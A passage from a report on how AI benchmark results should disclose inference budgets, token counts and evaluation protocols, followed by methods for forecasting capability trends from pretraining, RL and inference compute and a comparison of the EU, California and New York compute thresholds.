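| Item | What it lets a reader check |
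|---|---|
| Tokens allowed per task, and tokens used | Whether the runs ever came near the limit |
| Input, cached input, reasoning and answer tokens, counted separately | What the run cost and how much of it was thinking |
| Reasoning effort for each result | Which point on the capability curve the score represents |
| Cost and time per task, with the prices and date | Whether a saving comes from the model or from a new price list |
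| Number of attempts and the selection rule | Whether the score is for one answer or the best of several |
| Feedback and resubmission rules | Whether the model had help that users lack |
| Tools, scaffold and context handling | Whether the software around the model also changed |
| Provider and safeguards | Whether refusals or a degraded copy of the model lowered the score |
| Share of attempts that the budget ended | How much a larger budget could add |
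| Scores at several budgets | How much the model gains from more inference compute |

A model can use far fewer tokens than it is allowed. On HealthBench, where a cap of 10 million tokens brought almost no benefit, McFadyen and colleagues found that no attempt without feedback used up its budget, because the rule against repeated answers ended every one first. The flat curve therefore shows that the models ran out of new answers early, and we don't know what several million tokens of further work would have achieved.

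Token types matter because their prices differ so much. According to Artificial Analysis, running the Intelligence Index on Claude Fable 5.2 took 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens. At $40 per million, the output costs $11,000. The input would cost about $226,000 at the full price of $8 per million. But the firm lists a 98% discount for cached input (text the provider has stored from an earlier step), so the input would cost about $4,500 if it were all cached. Ignoring the fee for storing text, the total could be from about $16,000 to $237,000, depending on how much of the input was cached.

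Evaluators need to give the reasoning effort for each result, because the highest setting is not always the best. Anthropic first reported that Claude Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at max effort, then corrected this to high in its *System Card* (2026). The settings also differ between companies. IntuitionLabs describes an effort setting at OpenAI, a token budget for older Anthropic models, an adaptive effort setting for newer ones, and different controls for two generations of Google's Gemini. "High" can therefore mean very different amounts of thinking, so readers need the token count as well.

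Cost and time are easier to compare across companies, but both can change for commercial reasons. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the price of a million output tokens fell from $50 for Fable 5.1 to $40 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an optional fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast and costs $80 per million output tokens. An evaluator who reran a test in fast mode would report twice the cost and perhaps less than half the time for the same number of tokens.

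The rule for choosing which answer to score can affect results as much as the budget. When McFadyen and colleagues credited models with their best submission instead of their first, average scores rose by 6 points on FrontierMath and by 17 on HLE. An evaluator who allows resubmission should report both scores.

A change of scaffold can also look like an improvement in the model. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that tasks on Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, finished 1.9 times as fast as with GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure reflects both the new model and an update to Codex, the software through which the model operates a computer. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to report results for the old model with the new software, and ideally for the new model with the old software.

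Safeguards affect scores when they make a model refuse a task. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. If Mythos did better on a cyber benchmark at the same budget, the difference would not come from pretraining, RL or thinking time.

A larger budget could have changed only the attempts that ended because the budget ran out, so the share of those attempts is an upper limit on the possible gain. This assumes that the other rules stayed the same and that the model didn't plan around its limit. The table shows how attempts ended in the runs where McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct.

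| Benchmark | Solved | Ended by repeated answers | Ended by the budget | Highest possible score with a larger cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% | 79.0% |
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 69.7% |
| HLE | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% | 53.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 69.0% |

A larger cap could therefore add up to 13 points on TerminalBench but almost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro. Raising SWE-Bench Pro scores would require a better way to continue once the model starts repeating itself.

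A report of a composite score needs to include these details for every component, because a developer could raise the score by increasing the budget on only one or two of them. Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index from nine evaluations. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also combines many benchmarks.

### What only the developer can add

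Outsiders can rerun the previous model only while the developer still offers it, and even then they may not have the same scaffold. The developer can run both models under one protocol before launch. It also knows whether the new release has a new base model, continues the pretraining of the old one, or differs only in post-training. It can disclose which in one sentence, and system cards already have a place for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on model data and training.

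Scores with thinking off help show what training achieved without long reasoning, but only if the developer also reports token counts. Even with thinking off, a model can write more than its predecessor, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

A report that compares RL compute with pretraining compute should also state the unit, because RL's share in GPU-hours can differ from its share in operations. The developer should count operations, including those used to generate attempts during RL.

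### Which items support which conclusions

| Conclusion | What a reader needs |
|---|---|
| The new model is better at the same inference budget | Both models under one protocol, tokens and cost per task, and scores at overlapping budgets |
| RL contributed this much, and longer thinking that much | All of the above, for checkpoints before and after RL on the same base model |
| Pretraining, RL and longer thinking each contributed this much | All of the above, plus scores for the old and new base models with each RL recipe |

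The rerun of the previous model is the most valuable addition, because without it readers can't compare the two models, however detailed the account of the new one. Scores at several budgets come next, followed by the tokens used at each. With all three, readers can compare the models at any budget within the range tested for both, even if the developer reveals nothing about training.

To split a gain between RL and longer thinking, the reader also has to know that the base model stayed the same. Scores with thinking off are a weaker substitute for scores from the pre-RL checkpoint, because RL has also changed how the model behaves with thinking off.

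A three-way split also requires testing combinations such as the old base model with the new RL recipe, and a full RL run for each would be expensive. A developer could instead give both base models the same short RL run and test them at two or three inference budgets, though the result might not hold for larger amounts of RL. A forecaster needs these scores as well as the ratio of RL to pretraining compute to estimate the gain from another tenfold increase in RL compute, because the ratio doesn't measure how much RL improved performance.

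### Recommendations and official guidance

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores over a range of budgets, document the protocol and justify it by the purpose of the test, and compare model generations at matched budgets within a wide range they all share. They would also like evaluators to separate gains on new tasks from gains in reliability and savings in tokens.

AISI is also working to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the token budget until the range of tasks a model can solve stops growing. The right budget depends on the tasks, and AISI's fits suggest that a task that takes a human ten times as long needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens. In AISI's cyber tests, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' time horizon at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to 14.

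Reach is a noisy measure when each task gets only a few attempts. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has a 26% chance of achieving the required two successes in five attempts and a 62% chance in ten. Reach could therefore appear to stop growing because the evaluator made too few attempts. It could also stop because a rule against repeated answers ended the runs, as on HealthBench. A report that gives a minimum informative budget should also give the number of attempts and the share of runs that reached the limit.

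Official guidance covers most of the items that evaluators can supply, but covers budgets in less detail. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) comes from a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators report reasoning effort alongside results, and document the provider, the safeguards, the number of trials and how the trials were combined. It also recommends that they keep full logs with the model version and all settings, and report the uncertainty of their scores. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who couldn't supply a developer's training details.

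The network describes inference scaling as more relevant to agents, and its guidance leaves agents to other documents. That division doesn't fit the evidence very well, because scores on HLE, a question-and-answer benchmark without tools, rose by about 12 points with larger inference budgets in AISI's tests.

The network built on AI 800-2, voluntary draft guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until March 2026. One of the draft's three parts covers how to analyze and report results. The network refers evaluators to the draft and other documents for more on designing agent scaffolds.

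The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more general. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Reproducibility implies that evaluators should disclose a test's inference budget, because nobody can repeat the test without knowing it. But a test at one very small budget can also be reproducible. External validity, which means that results hold outside the test, is a better argument for reporting a capability curve, because real users' budgets vary widely.

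### Three releases from 2026

For Claude Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis reports the effort setting, input and output tokens, prices, cost and time alongside the score. A reader can see that the model scores 65 at max effort and what other models scored at their own settings, but not how much of the 65 depends on the large budget. Working that out requires scores at lower effort. A comparison with Fable 5.1 requires scores for both models on the same version of the index at overlapping token counts. Comparing costs alone would mislead, because the price of the same tokens fell 20% between the two models.

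Separating gains from pretraining and RL is even harder for this family of models. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, *Behold Mythos!* listed its parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. An analyst working from that release can compare finished models but can't tell which stage of training produced the gain.

OpenAI's latest models allow a somewhat stronger conclusion if they get better results with less inference compute. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models do better on demanding tasks while using fewer output tokens. OpenAI also reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

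These two results set a minimum on the gain at equal time, assuming more time never lowers a score. Astra would score at least 72.6% with 75 minutes, and Sol would score at most 65.7% with 40, so Astra leads by at least 6.9 points at either limit. When a new model scores higher but also uses more time, two results are not enough to set such a minimum.

Longer runs can't explain Astra's gain on OSWorld, but faster chips or more computation per token might explain part of it, because the comparison measures run length in minutes. The figures also don't separate gains from pretraining from gains from RL. For GPT-6.2, a reader can draw the same kind of conclusion from any two scores reported with token counts, as long as the scaffold and the number of attempts stayed the same.

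Evaluators depend less on developers' reports when a model's weights are open, because any laboratory with enough hardware can test the model at budgets of its own choice. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* describes software that counts the thinking tokens of models like Qwen3 and forces them to begin their answer when they reach a limit. Outsiders can vary this limit to draw a capability curve, although cutting off a model's thinking can lower its score.

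The weights from after RL are enough for a matched-budget comparison. To work out how much of the gain came from RL and how much from longer thinking, outsiders also need the checkpoint from before RL, which the Allen Institute for AI released for Olmo 3. Even with both checkpoints, they can't work out from the weights alone how much compute went into RL.

### Secrecy, hidden reasoning and unequal tokens

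Developers have commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret, but most items on the list don't reveal those methods. Customers can already measure scores, token use and cost. The ratio of RL to pretraining compute is more sensitive, because competitors could use it to plan their own training. A developer could publish a range, such as 10% to 100%, or give the exact figure only to a government institute. With a range that wide, readers could tell whether another tenfold increase in RL would be cheap, but they couldn't estimate the gain from it.

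Some companies hide the text of a model's reasoning, but they can still report its length. IntuitionLabs found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all bill reasoning tokens at the same rate as visible output, so an outside evaluator can usually get the total number of tokens from the bill. The total doesn't show whether the tokens came from one long chain or several parallel ones, so the developer should disclose any parallel attempts that the product makes internally.

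A more serious objection is that a token is not the same unit across models. Companies split text into tokens differently, and a larger model uses more compute on each one. Money and time have the problems described above, so evaluators should report both alongside token counts. A developer could also publish the ratio of the new model's compute per token to the old model's, which reveals much less than the number of parameters. If the new model used half as many tokens but three times the compute on each, a reader would know that it needed 50% more compute per task.

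### Making the measurements affordable

A full set of curves costs less than the number of versions suggests, because lower effort settings use fewer tokens. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes with five or six effort settings each, according to Raschka in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, which makes 15 to 18 versions to test. If each setting uses three times as many tokens as the one below, adding four lower settings to a test at the highest one raises the bill by only 49%.

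Most of the expense comes from testing at the highest budgets. At Fable 5.2's average cost of $26.54 per task, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $13,000, and rerunning the previous model would add to that. An evaluator can use the highest budget on only a random subset of tasks, with enough long ones to show where smaller budgets fail. McFadyen and colleagues used at most 100 tasks from each main benchmark to limit the expense. They warn that their scores are therefore not directly comparable with published ones, so an evaluator should test both models on the same subset.

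An evaluator can save more by continuing only the attempts that ran out of budget. On TerminalBench with feedback, that would be 13% of attempts, and the rest would keep their results. To do this, the evaluator has to store the state of each attempt, including the files and programs the agent was using.

Extra attempts at the same tasks are often a poor use of money. Suppose the average success rate is 50%, and success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. One attempt at each of 100 tasks gives an average with a standard error of 5 points. Making five attempts at each task costs five times as much and reduces the error only to about 4.2 points. One attempt at each of 500 tasks would cost the same and reduce it to 2.2. Repeated attempts are more useful when an evaluator compares two budgets on the same tasks, because differences in task difficulty partly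 cancel out.

Setting tasks aside for adjusting prompts and settings also makes the reported score less precise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% of a benchmark for these adjustments and only the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported score. On a 100-task benchmark with a 50% success rate, the standard error would then be 9 to 11 points, too large to detect most of the gains that analysts want to divide between inference-time compute and the base model. An evaluator who uses the same simple scaffold for every model can set aside far fewer tasks for adjustments.

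Evaluators can also stop once the estimate is precise enough. For a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points, they need about 384 independent tasks if the model's success rate is near 50%, and about 138 if it is near 90%. They should run the tasks in random order and fix the target width in advance. Stopping as soon as the new model appears to be ahead would exaggerate its gain, because the test would tend to end during a lucky run.

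AISI is developing ways to forecast high-budget results from low-budget runs, which would save more than any of these designs. An evaluator who uses such a forecast should label it as an estimate and check it with at least a few full-budget runs, because a curve that rises steadily at small budgets can flatten soon after.

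## Extrapolating the separate components in a forecast

The growth rate of a capability trend depends on the inference budget, so a forecaster has to choose a budget before extrapolating. AISI fitted a trend to a year of frontier models on its cyber tasks, first with 2.5 million tokens per task and then with 50 million. The trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the 80% time horizon at the smaller budget had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. A trend 60% steeper would double every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold a year. This calculation combines estimates from somewhat different periods, so it only illustrates the size of the effect.

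The budget changes the level as well as the slope. At the frontier, the rise from about 2 hours to 14 at the larger budget amounts to 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at one doubling every 4.7 months. An equation with an interaction term describes both effects:

log2(horizon) = a + b × years + c × log10(budget) + d × years × log10(budget)

At a fixed budget, the horizon doubles b + d × log10(budget) times a year. If d were zero, every budget would give the same doubling time. AISI's result implies that d is positive for cyber tasks, meaning that newer models gain more from extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found much weaker evidence of this on other benchmarks, so a forecaster shouldn't apply the 60% figure to mathematics or office work.

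### How a fixed cap bends the trend

A token cap affects long tasks first because they need more tokens. AISI's fits give a power law,

tokens needed = k × (human time)^e, with e between about 0.7 and 1.0

so a 20-fold larger budget makes room for tasks 20 to 72 times as long. The frontier horizon rose only sevenfold, which suggests that many failures at the larger budget had causes other than a shortage of tokens.

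In an invented example, every model needs 2 million tokens per hour of human work, and the evaluator stops each attempt at 10 million.

| Model | Horizon without a cap | Horizon with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Middle | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Newest | 16 hours | 5 hours |

The horizon quadruples with each release without the cap, but progress seems to have nearly stopped with it, because the newest model runs out of tokens on any task longer than five hours. Once models reach that limit, the measured horizon can grow only as fast as newer models need fewer tokens for the same task.

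AISI keeps the small cap partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. Its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. The 14-hour horizon at 50 million tokens is therefore longer than any task in the suite, and the steeper trend depends partly on extrapolating a fitted curve beyond the data.

### Growth rates and limits

A component forecast uses separate growth rates for pretraining, RL and inference, and slows or stops each component's growth when that component reaches its limit. The total should be expressed in doublings of time horizon or in log-odds, not percentage points.

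For training compute, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use three yearly growth factors:

effective compute after t years = C0 × (g_i × g_h × g_a)^t

Here g_i is growth in investment, g_h is growth in computation per dollar, and g_a is progress in algorithms and data. Suppose investment grows 2.86-fold a year, computation per dollar 1.4-fold, and algorithms and data improve threefold, so that effective compute grows 12-fold. If investment levels off, effective compute still grows 4.2-fold a year. If the time horizon is a power law in effective compute, it would then double 58% as often, since log 4.2 / log 12 is 0.58. A shortage of money or chips would slow the pretraining component without stopping it, while a shortage of useful text would also lower g_a.

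Fogelson and colleagues also give a simple reason to expect a power law. If a task consists of independent steps and the model fails each one with probability ε, the longest task it completes half the time (its horizon) has about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. Even if compute grew 12-fold each year, the horizon would double only every 22 months, but METR measured a doubling every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Under these assumptions, better pretraining loss alone explains only part of that growth. Models can also recover from mistakes, which the formula leaves out, and RL and longer thinking may have helped them do so.

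Compute and the supply of tasks with checkable results both limit RL. Growth in RL compute must slow once RL takes up a large share of training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that needed more judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

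In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam reports a related gap between horizons extrapolated from METR's chart and OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as those in the companies' data. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam finds that the gap is widening, so progress on real work does not trail the benchmark by a fixed delay. A forecast for research or office work needs a lower growth rate for the RL component than a forecast for checkable programming tasks.

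Inference compute can grow until the AI costs as much as a human, or until extra tokens stop helping. *When Agents Slow Down* gives a way to find the second limit. If ten independent attempts are compared with one more from the same agent, the best of the eleven will be among the ten 10 times out of 11, which corresponds to a gain of 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Agents that worked in one long session kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but their gains per tenfold increase eventually declined. Once that gain falls below 400 points, additional tokens help more in a fresh attempt. This comparison assumes that somebody can pick out the best answer.

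### The two-sigmoid model

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a component model to METR's data in February 2026. It multiplies a model's base capability by a boost from reasoning:

horizon = γ1 × b(date) × (1 + γ2 × r(date))

The functions b and r are sigmoids, S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1, and γ1 and γ2 set the size of their contributions. For a model without reasoning, r is zero. Each sigmoid grows almost exponentially at first and is steepest at its inflection point, halfway up.

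Because the model multiplies the base and reasoning components, rapid growth in reasoning can keep the product rising after the base has levelled off. Ge and colleagues prove this for a simplified product of any number of evenly spaced sigmoids. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, more slowly as each component levels off, and hardly at all after the last. An apparently steady exponential trend could therefore consist of several technologies that each arrived in time to replace the one before, and it would continue only if another arrived.

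Ge and colleagues' fit uses the 15 models that METR labelled state of the art, released between February 2019 and November 2025. It places the inflection point for base capability on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. They also fitted a single sigmoid to the horizons, with an inflection point on 6 June 2025.

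| Curve | Mean squared error on the horizon |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 511.80 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,874.67 |

These errors are poor evidence about the shape of the trend. The two-exponential version turns into METR's curve as γ2 approaches zero, so it could have matched METR's error if Ge and colleagues had fitted it to minimise this measure. Its error is eight times as large because they fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks instead. The single sigmoid has the lowest error partly because they fitted it to minimise squared error. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 10% miss the same weight at one minute as at two hours. In squared minutes, the miss at two hours counts 14,400 times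 as much.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their model has more parameters, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They consider both the plateau and continued exponential growth plausible.

Even less data supports the split between base capability and reasoning. At most seven of the 15 models used reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without it, and every other model in the sample released after October 2024 is a reasoning model. The sample therefore has almost no direct observations of base capability after its supposed inflection point in November 2024. Continued growth in base capability, together with a smaller boost from reasoning, could fit the same horizons. The reasoning term also combines the effects of RL and longer thinking, which have different costs and limits.

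Another weakness is that the projection's only inputs are a model's release date and whether it reasons. The projection would stay the same if developers doubled their spending on training or ran out of chips. A forecast meant to show the effect of such changes needs compute, cost or data as inputs.

### Checking the plateau against later models

The single sigmoid was already too low when the paper appeared. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which this fit places in June 2025. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the fitted ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, with a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval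 of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

The two-sigmoid model allows more growth. After June 2026 each factor can still grow but cannot double, so the horizon must stay below four times its June level. Extending METR's seven-month doubling trend from GPT-5 gives a June level of roughly 6 hours, and so a ceiling of about 25 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, contains METR's newest measurements, which use a suite with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the main results: GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

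A 40-hour horizon is well above 25 hours, but neither number is precise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, enough to bring Astra back under the ceiling. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate is stronger evidence against the plateau than the horizon's level. Even so, a trend fitted mostly to earlier models would barely show a slowdown that started in July yet.

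METR had rejected logistic curves, which have the same S-shape, before the predicted plateau was due. It objected that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. The ceiling predicted by the single sigmoid did not hold, which supports that objection.

Extending the old exponential didn't work well either. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, already adjusted upward from the long-run trend, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours. The 80th percentile was 40 hours, about the same as Astra's horizon in September.

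### Why progress sped up after 2024

The faster growth could be a temporary boost from inference, a temporary boost from RL, or a lasting change in how quickly developers improve their models. All three would produce a steeper line on METR's chart, but they lead to different forecasts.

| Explanation | Expected growth from here | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| One-off rise in inference | Returns to the pre-2024 rate when spending per task reaches its limit | Rising cost ratios, with little acceleration at a fixed budget |
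| One-off rise in RL | Slows after RL takes a large share of training compute, but keeps the ground gained | Acceleration at a fixed budget, mainly on checkable tasks |
| Lasting change | Stays fast or speeds up | Acceleration at a fixed budget that outlasts the RL scale-up and reaches many kinds of task |

An explanation based only on inference compute is the hardest to defend. The cost ratio on METR's software tasks has stayed flat, and AISI saw faster progress with the cap held at 2.5 million tokens. AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were above even the faster trend. The cap doesn't hold inference entirely constant, because on short tasks a reasoning model can use more tokens than its predecessor and still stay under the cap.

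If the RL explanation is right, progress should slow once RL uses about as much compute as pretraining. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought scaling up RL might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Progress did speed up, with the horizon doubling every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, but there were no very large jumps. By November 2026 the horizon was doubling about every 110 days, more than a year after xAI's chart suggested that Grok 4 had reached the point where RL and pretraining compute were about equal. That counts against an early slowdown, though other developers may have reached that point later, and total training compute has kept growing. The weak results on judgment tasks fit the RL explanation well.

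Even if RL sped up growth only temporarily, models would keep what they gained. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months instead of every seven for two years, it would end up about nine times as long as under the old trend. If growth then returned to the old rate, the horizon would stay nearly two years ahead of that trend.

The most direct evidence for a lasting change comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority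 of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Progress was already faster during the baseline period, so the estimate describes a further acceleration and doesn't explain the one in 2024.

Part of the change around 2024 may come from the unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o's horizon was around ten minutes, so the frontier was in this range in 2024. This effect can't explain rapid growth from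 five hours to a work week, but measurements of very long tasks have their own problems. METR (2026) reports that only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the suite it introduced in January 2026 had measured human times.

The AI Futures model, from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, accounts for inference scaling mainly through its estimate of the current doubling time. One of its developers used a median of 5.5 months, slower than the recent trend, partly in case the recent acceleration was temporary. The developer thought inference scaling had produced little of the recent progress, and would have chosen a slower rate if it had seemed to contribute more. The model's definition of an automated coder also includes efficiency, so an AI that could replace programmers only at enormous cost would not yet qualify.

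This approach is simple, but it combines all three explanations into one number. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that growth will soon return to a seven-month doubling time should simulate that outcome separately, because a single intermediate rate would give a path that doesn't match any of the explanations.

### From costly answers to cheap ones

Training the next model on the old one's best answers can turn inference gains into training gains with little extra compute. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model from the first section, which used 1.2 × 10^25 operations in pretraining, solves each of a million hard problems in 10% of its attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, it finds at least one correct answer to 99.9% of them. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, this takes 1.3 × 10^23 operations, about 1% of the pretraining compute. One round of training on a correct answer to each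 solved problem adds 6 × 10^21 operations.

If the training works, the next model solves similar problems on the first attempt. The developer can then give the new model 64 attempts at harder problems and repeat the process. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, improved in a similar way by training on moves it had chosen after a long search.

Yue and colleagues' experiments with a stronger teacher suggest that the first round can work, at least for small open models. It is less certain whether frontier developers repeat the loop with their own models, and MIRI calls the evidence circumstantial. Models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the Chinchilla-optimal size, which makes it cheaper to generate training data. But smaller models also cost less to run for customers, so developers would have reason to build them anyway.

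The method needs a reliable way to select good answers. Without one, the new model learns the old model's mistakes along with its successes. Like RL, the method should therefore help most with mathematics and programming. It also can't use correct answers that the old model never produces.

A limit on inference spending per task only partly limits the benefit of inference. A customer won't pay $10,000 for an answer that a human would supply for $1,000, but a developer might if training on the answer improves a model that millions of people use. A component forecast that treats inference and training as independent will leave out the gains from training on such answers.

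Falling prices make expensive results affordable even without such training. If a result costs F times too much and the price of that capability falls by a factor of p each year, the delay is

years until affordable = log F / log p

A result that costs 100 times too much would become affordable in 2.8 years if costs fell 5.3-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimated on GPQA Diamond. It would take 13 months at 73-fold a year, MIRI's median estimate for the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. MIRI's estimate is very uncertain. Weighting the more precise trends more heavily gives a 32,000-fold yearly fall, or 27-fold after MIRI leaves out one threshold distorted by the high cost of o1. Forecasters should give one date for when a capability first exists and another for when people can afford to use it widely.

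### One forecast worked both ways

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 8 hours, and the horizon doubled three times over the past year. Extrapolating this as a single trend gives nine more doublings in three years, for a horizon of 4,096 hours, or about two working years.

The component forecast starts from the same past growth but attributes one doubling each to pretraining, RL and inference. All the inputs are invented:

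- Pretraining keeps adding one doubling a year for three years.
- RL adds one doubling per tenfold increase in compute. It grows tenfold a year for two years, until it matches pretraining compute, and fourfold a year after that.
- Inference adds one doubling per tenfold increase in the cost ratio. The ratio is now 3%, grows tenfold a year and stops at 100%.

In the third year RL adds log10(4), or 0.6 doublings. Inference can add only log10(100/3), or 1.52 doublings, before it reaches its limit.

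| Year | Doublings that year | Component forecast | Single trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 64 hours | 64 hours |
| 2 | 2.5 | 370 hours | 512 hours |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1,100 hours | 4,096 hours |

The forecasts are identical after one year, so a year of accurate predictions would give the forecaster no reason to prefer either method. After three years, they differ by a factor of 3.7. If pretraining and RL continued at their third-year rates, the component forecast would reach 4,096 hours about 14 months later than the single trend.

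The gap depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Change | Horizon after three years | Single trend divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,100 hours | 3.7 |
| Buyers stop at a cost ratio of 10% | 560 hours | 7.3 |
| RL has already matched pretraining compute | 640 hours | 6.4 |
| RL runs out of suitable tasks after two years | 740 hours | 5.6 |
| The same inference compute costs a third as much each year | 3,000 hours | 1.4 |
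| The doubling credited to inference came from pretraining | 3,100 hours | 1.3 |

If costs fall, inference compute can grow tenfold a year while the cost ratio grows only 3.3-fold, so the ratio doesn't reach 100% until almost the end of the third year. The last row changes only how the forecaster explains the past year, and this removes most of the gap. On METR's software tasks, where the cost ratio has been flat, that row fits the evidence better than the original inputs do.

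The calculation adds the doublings and leaves out any further interaction between the components. The component forecast is too low if a better base model makes RL more productive, as in the chess experiments, and too high if one chip shortage slows pretraining, RL and inference together.

The token budget used to measure the original trend can matter more than any of these changes. Suppose the rate of three doublings a year came from tests at 50 million tokens, and tests at 2.5 million would have given a rate lower by AISI's factor of 1.6. The single trend would then double 1.9 times a year and reach about 390 hours after three years, roughly a tenth of the original forecast, even from the same 8-hour starting point.

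## Setting compute thresholds when capability also depends on inference

A compute threshold places extra legal duties on the developers of models trained with more than a set number of operations. The European Union, California and New York each have one. All three count the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL), but none counts the inference compute a model uses after release.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
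|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (operations) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Includes RL? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Includes generating synthetic training data? | Yes, unless the data are public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Includes inference in deployment? | No | No | No |

### What belongs in the total

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, such as serious harm to public health or security across the EU. These duties have applied since August 2025. Enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU amended the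 Act in May 2026, mainly to address practical problems such as missing technical standards.

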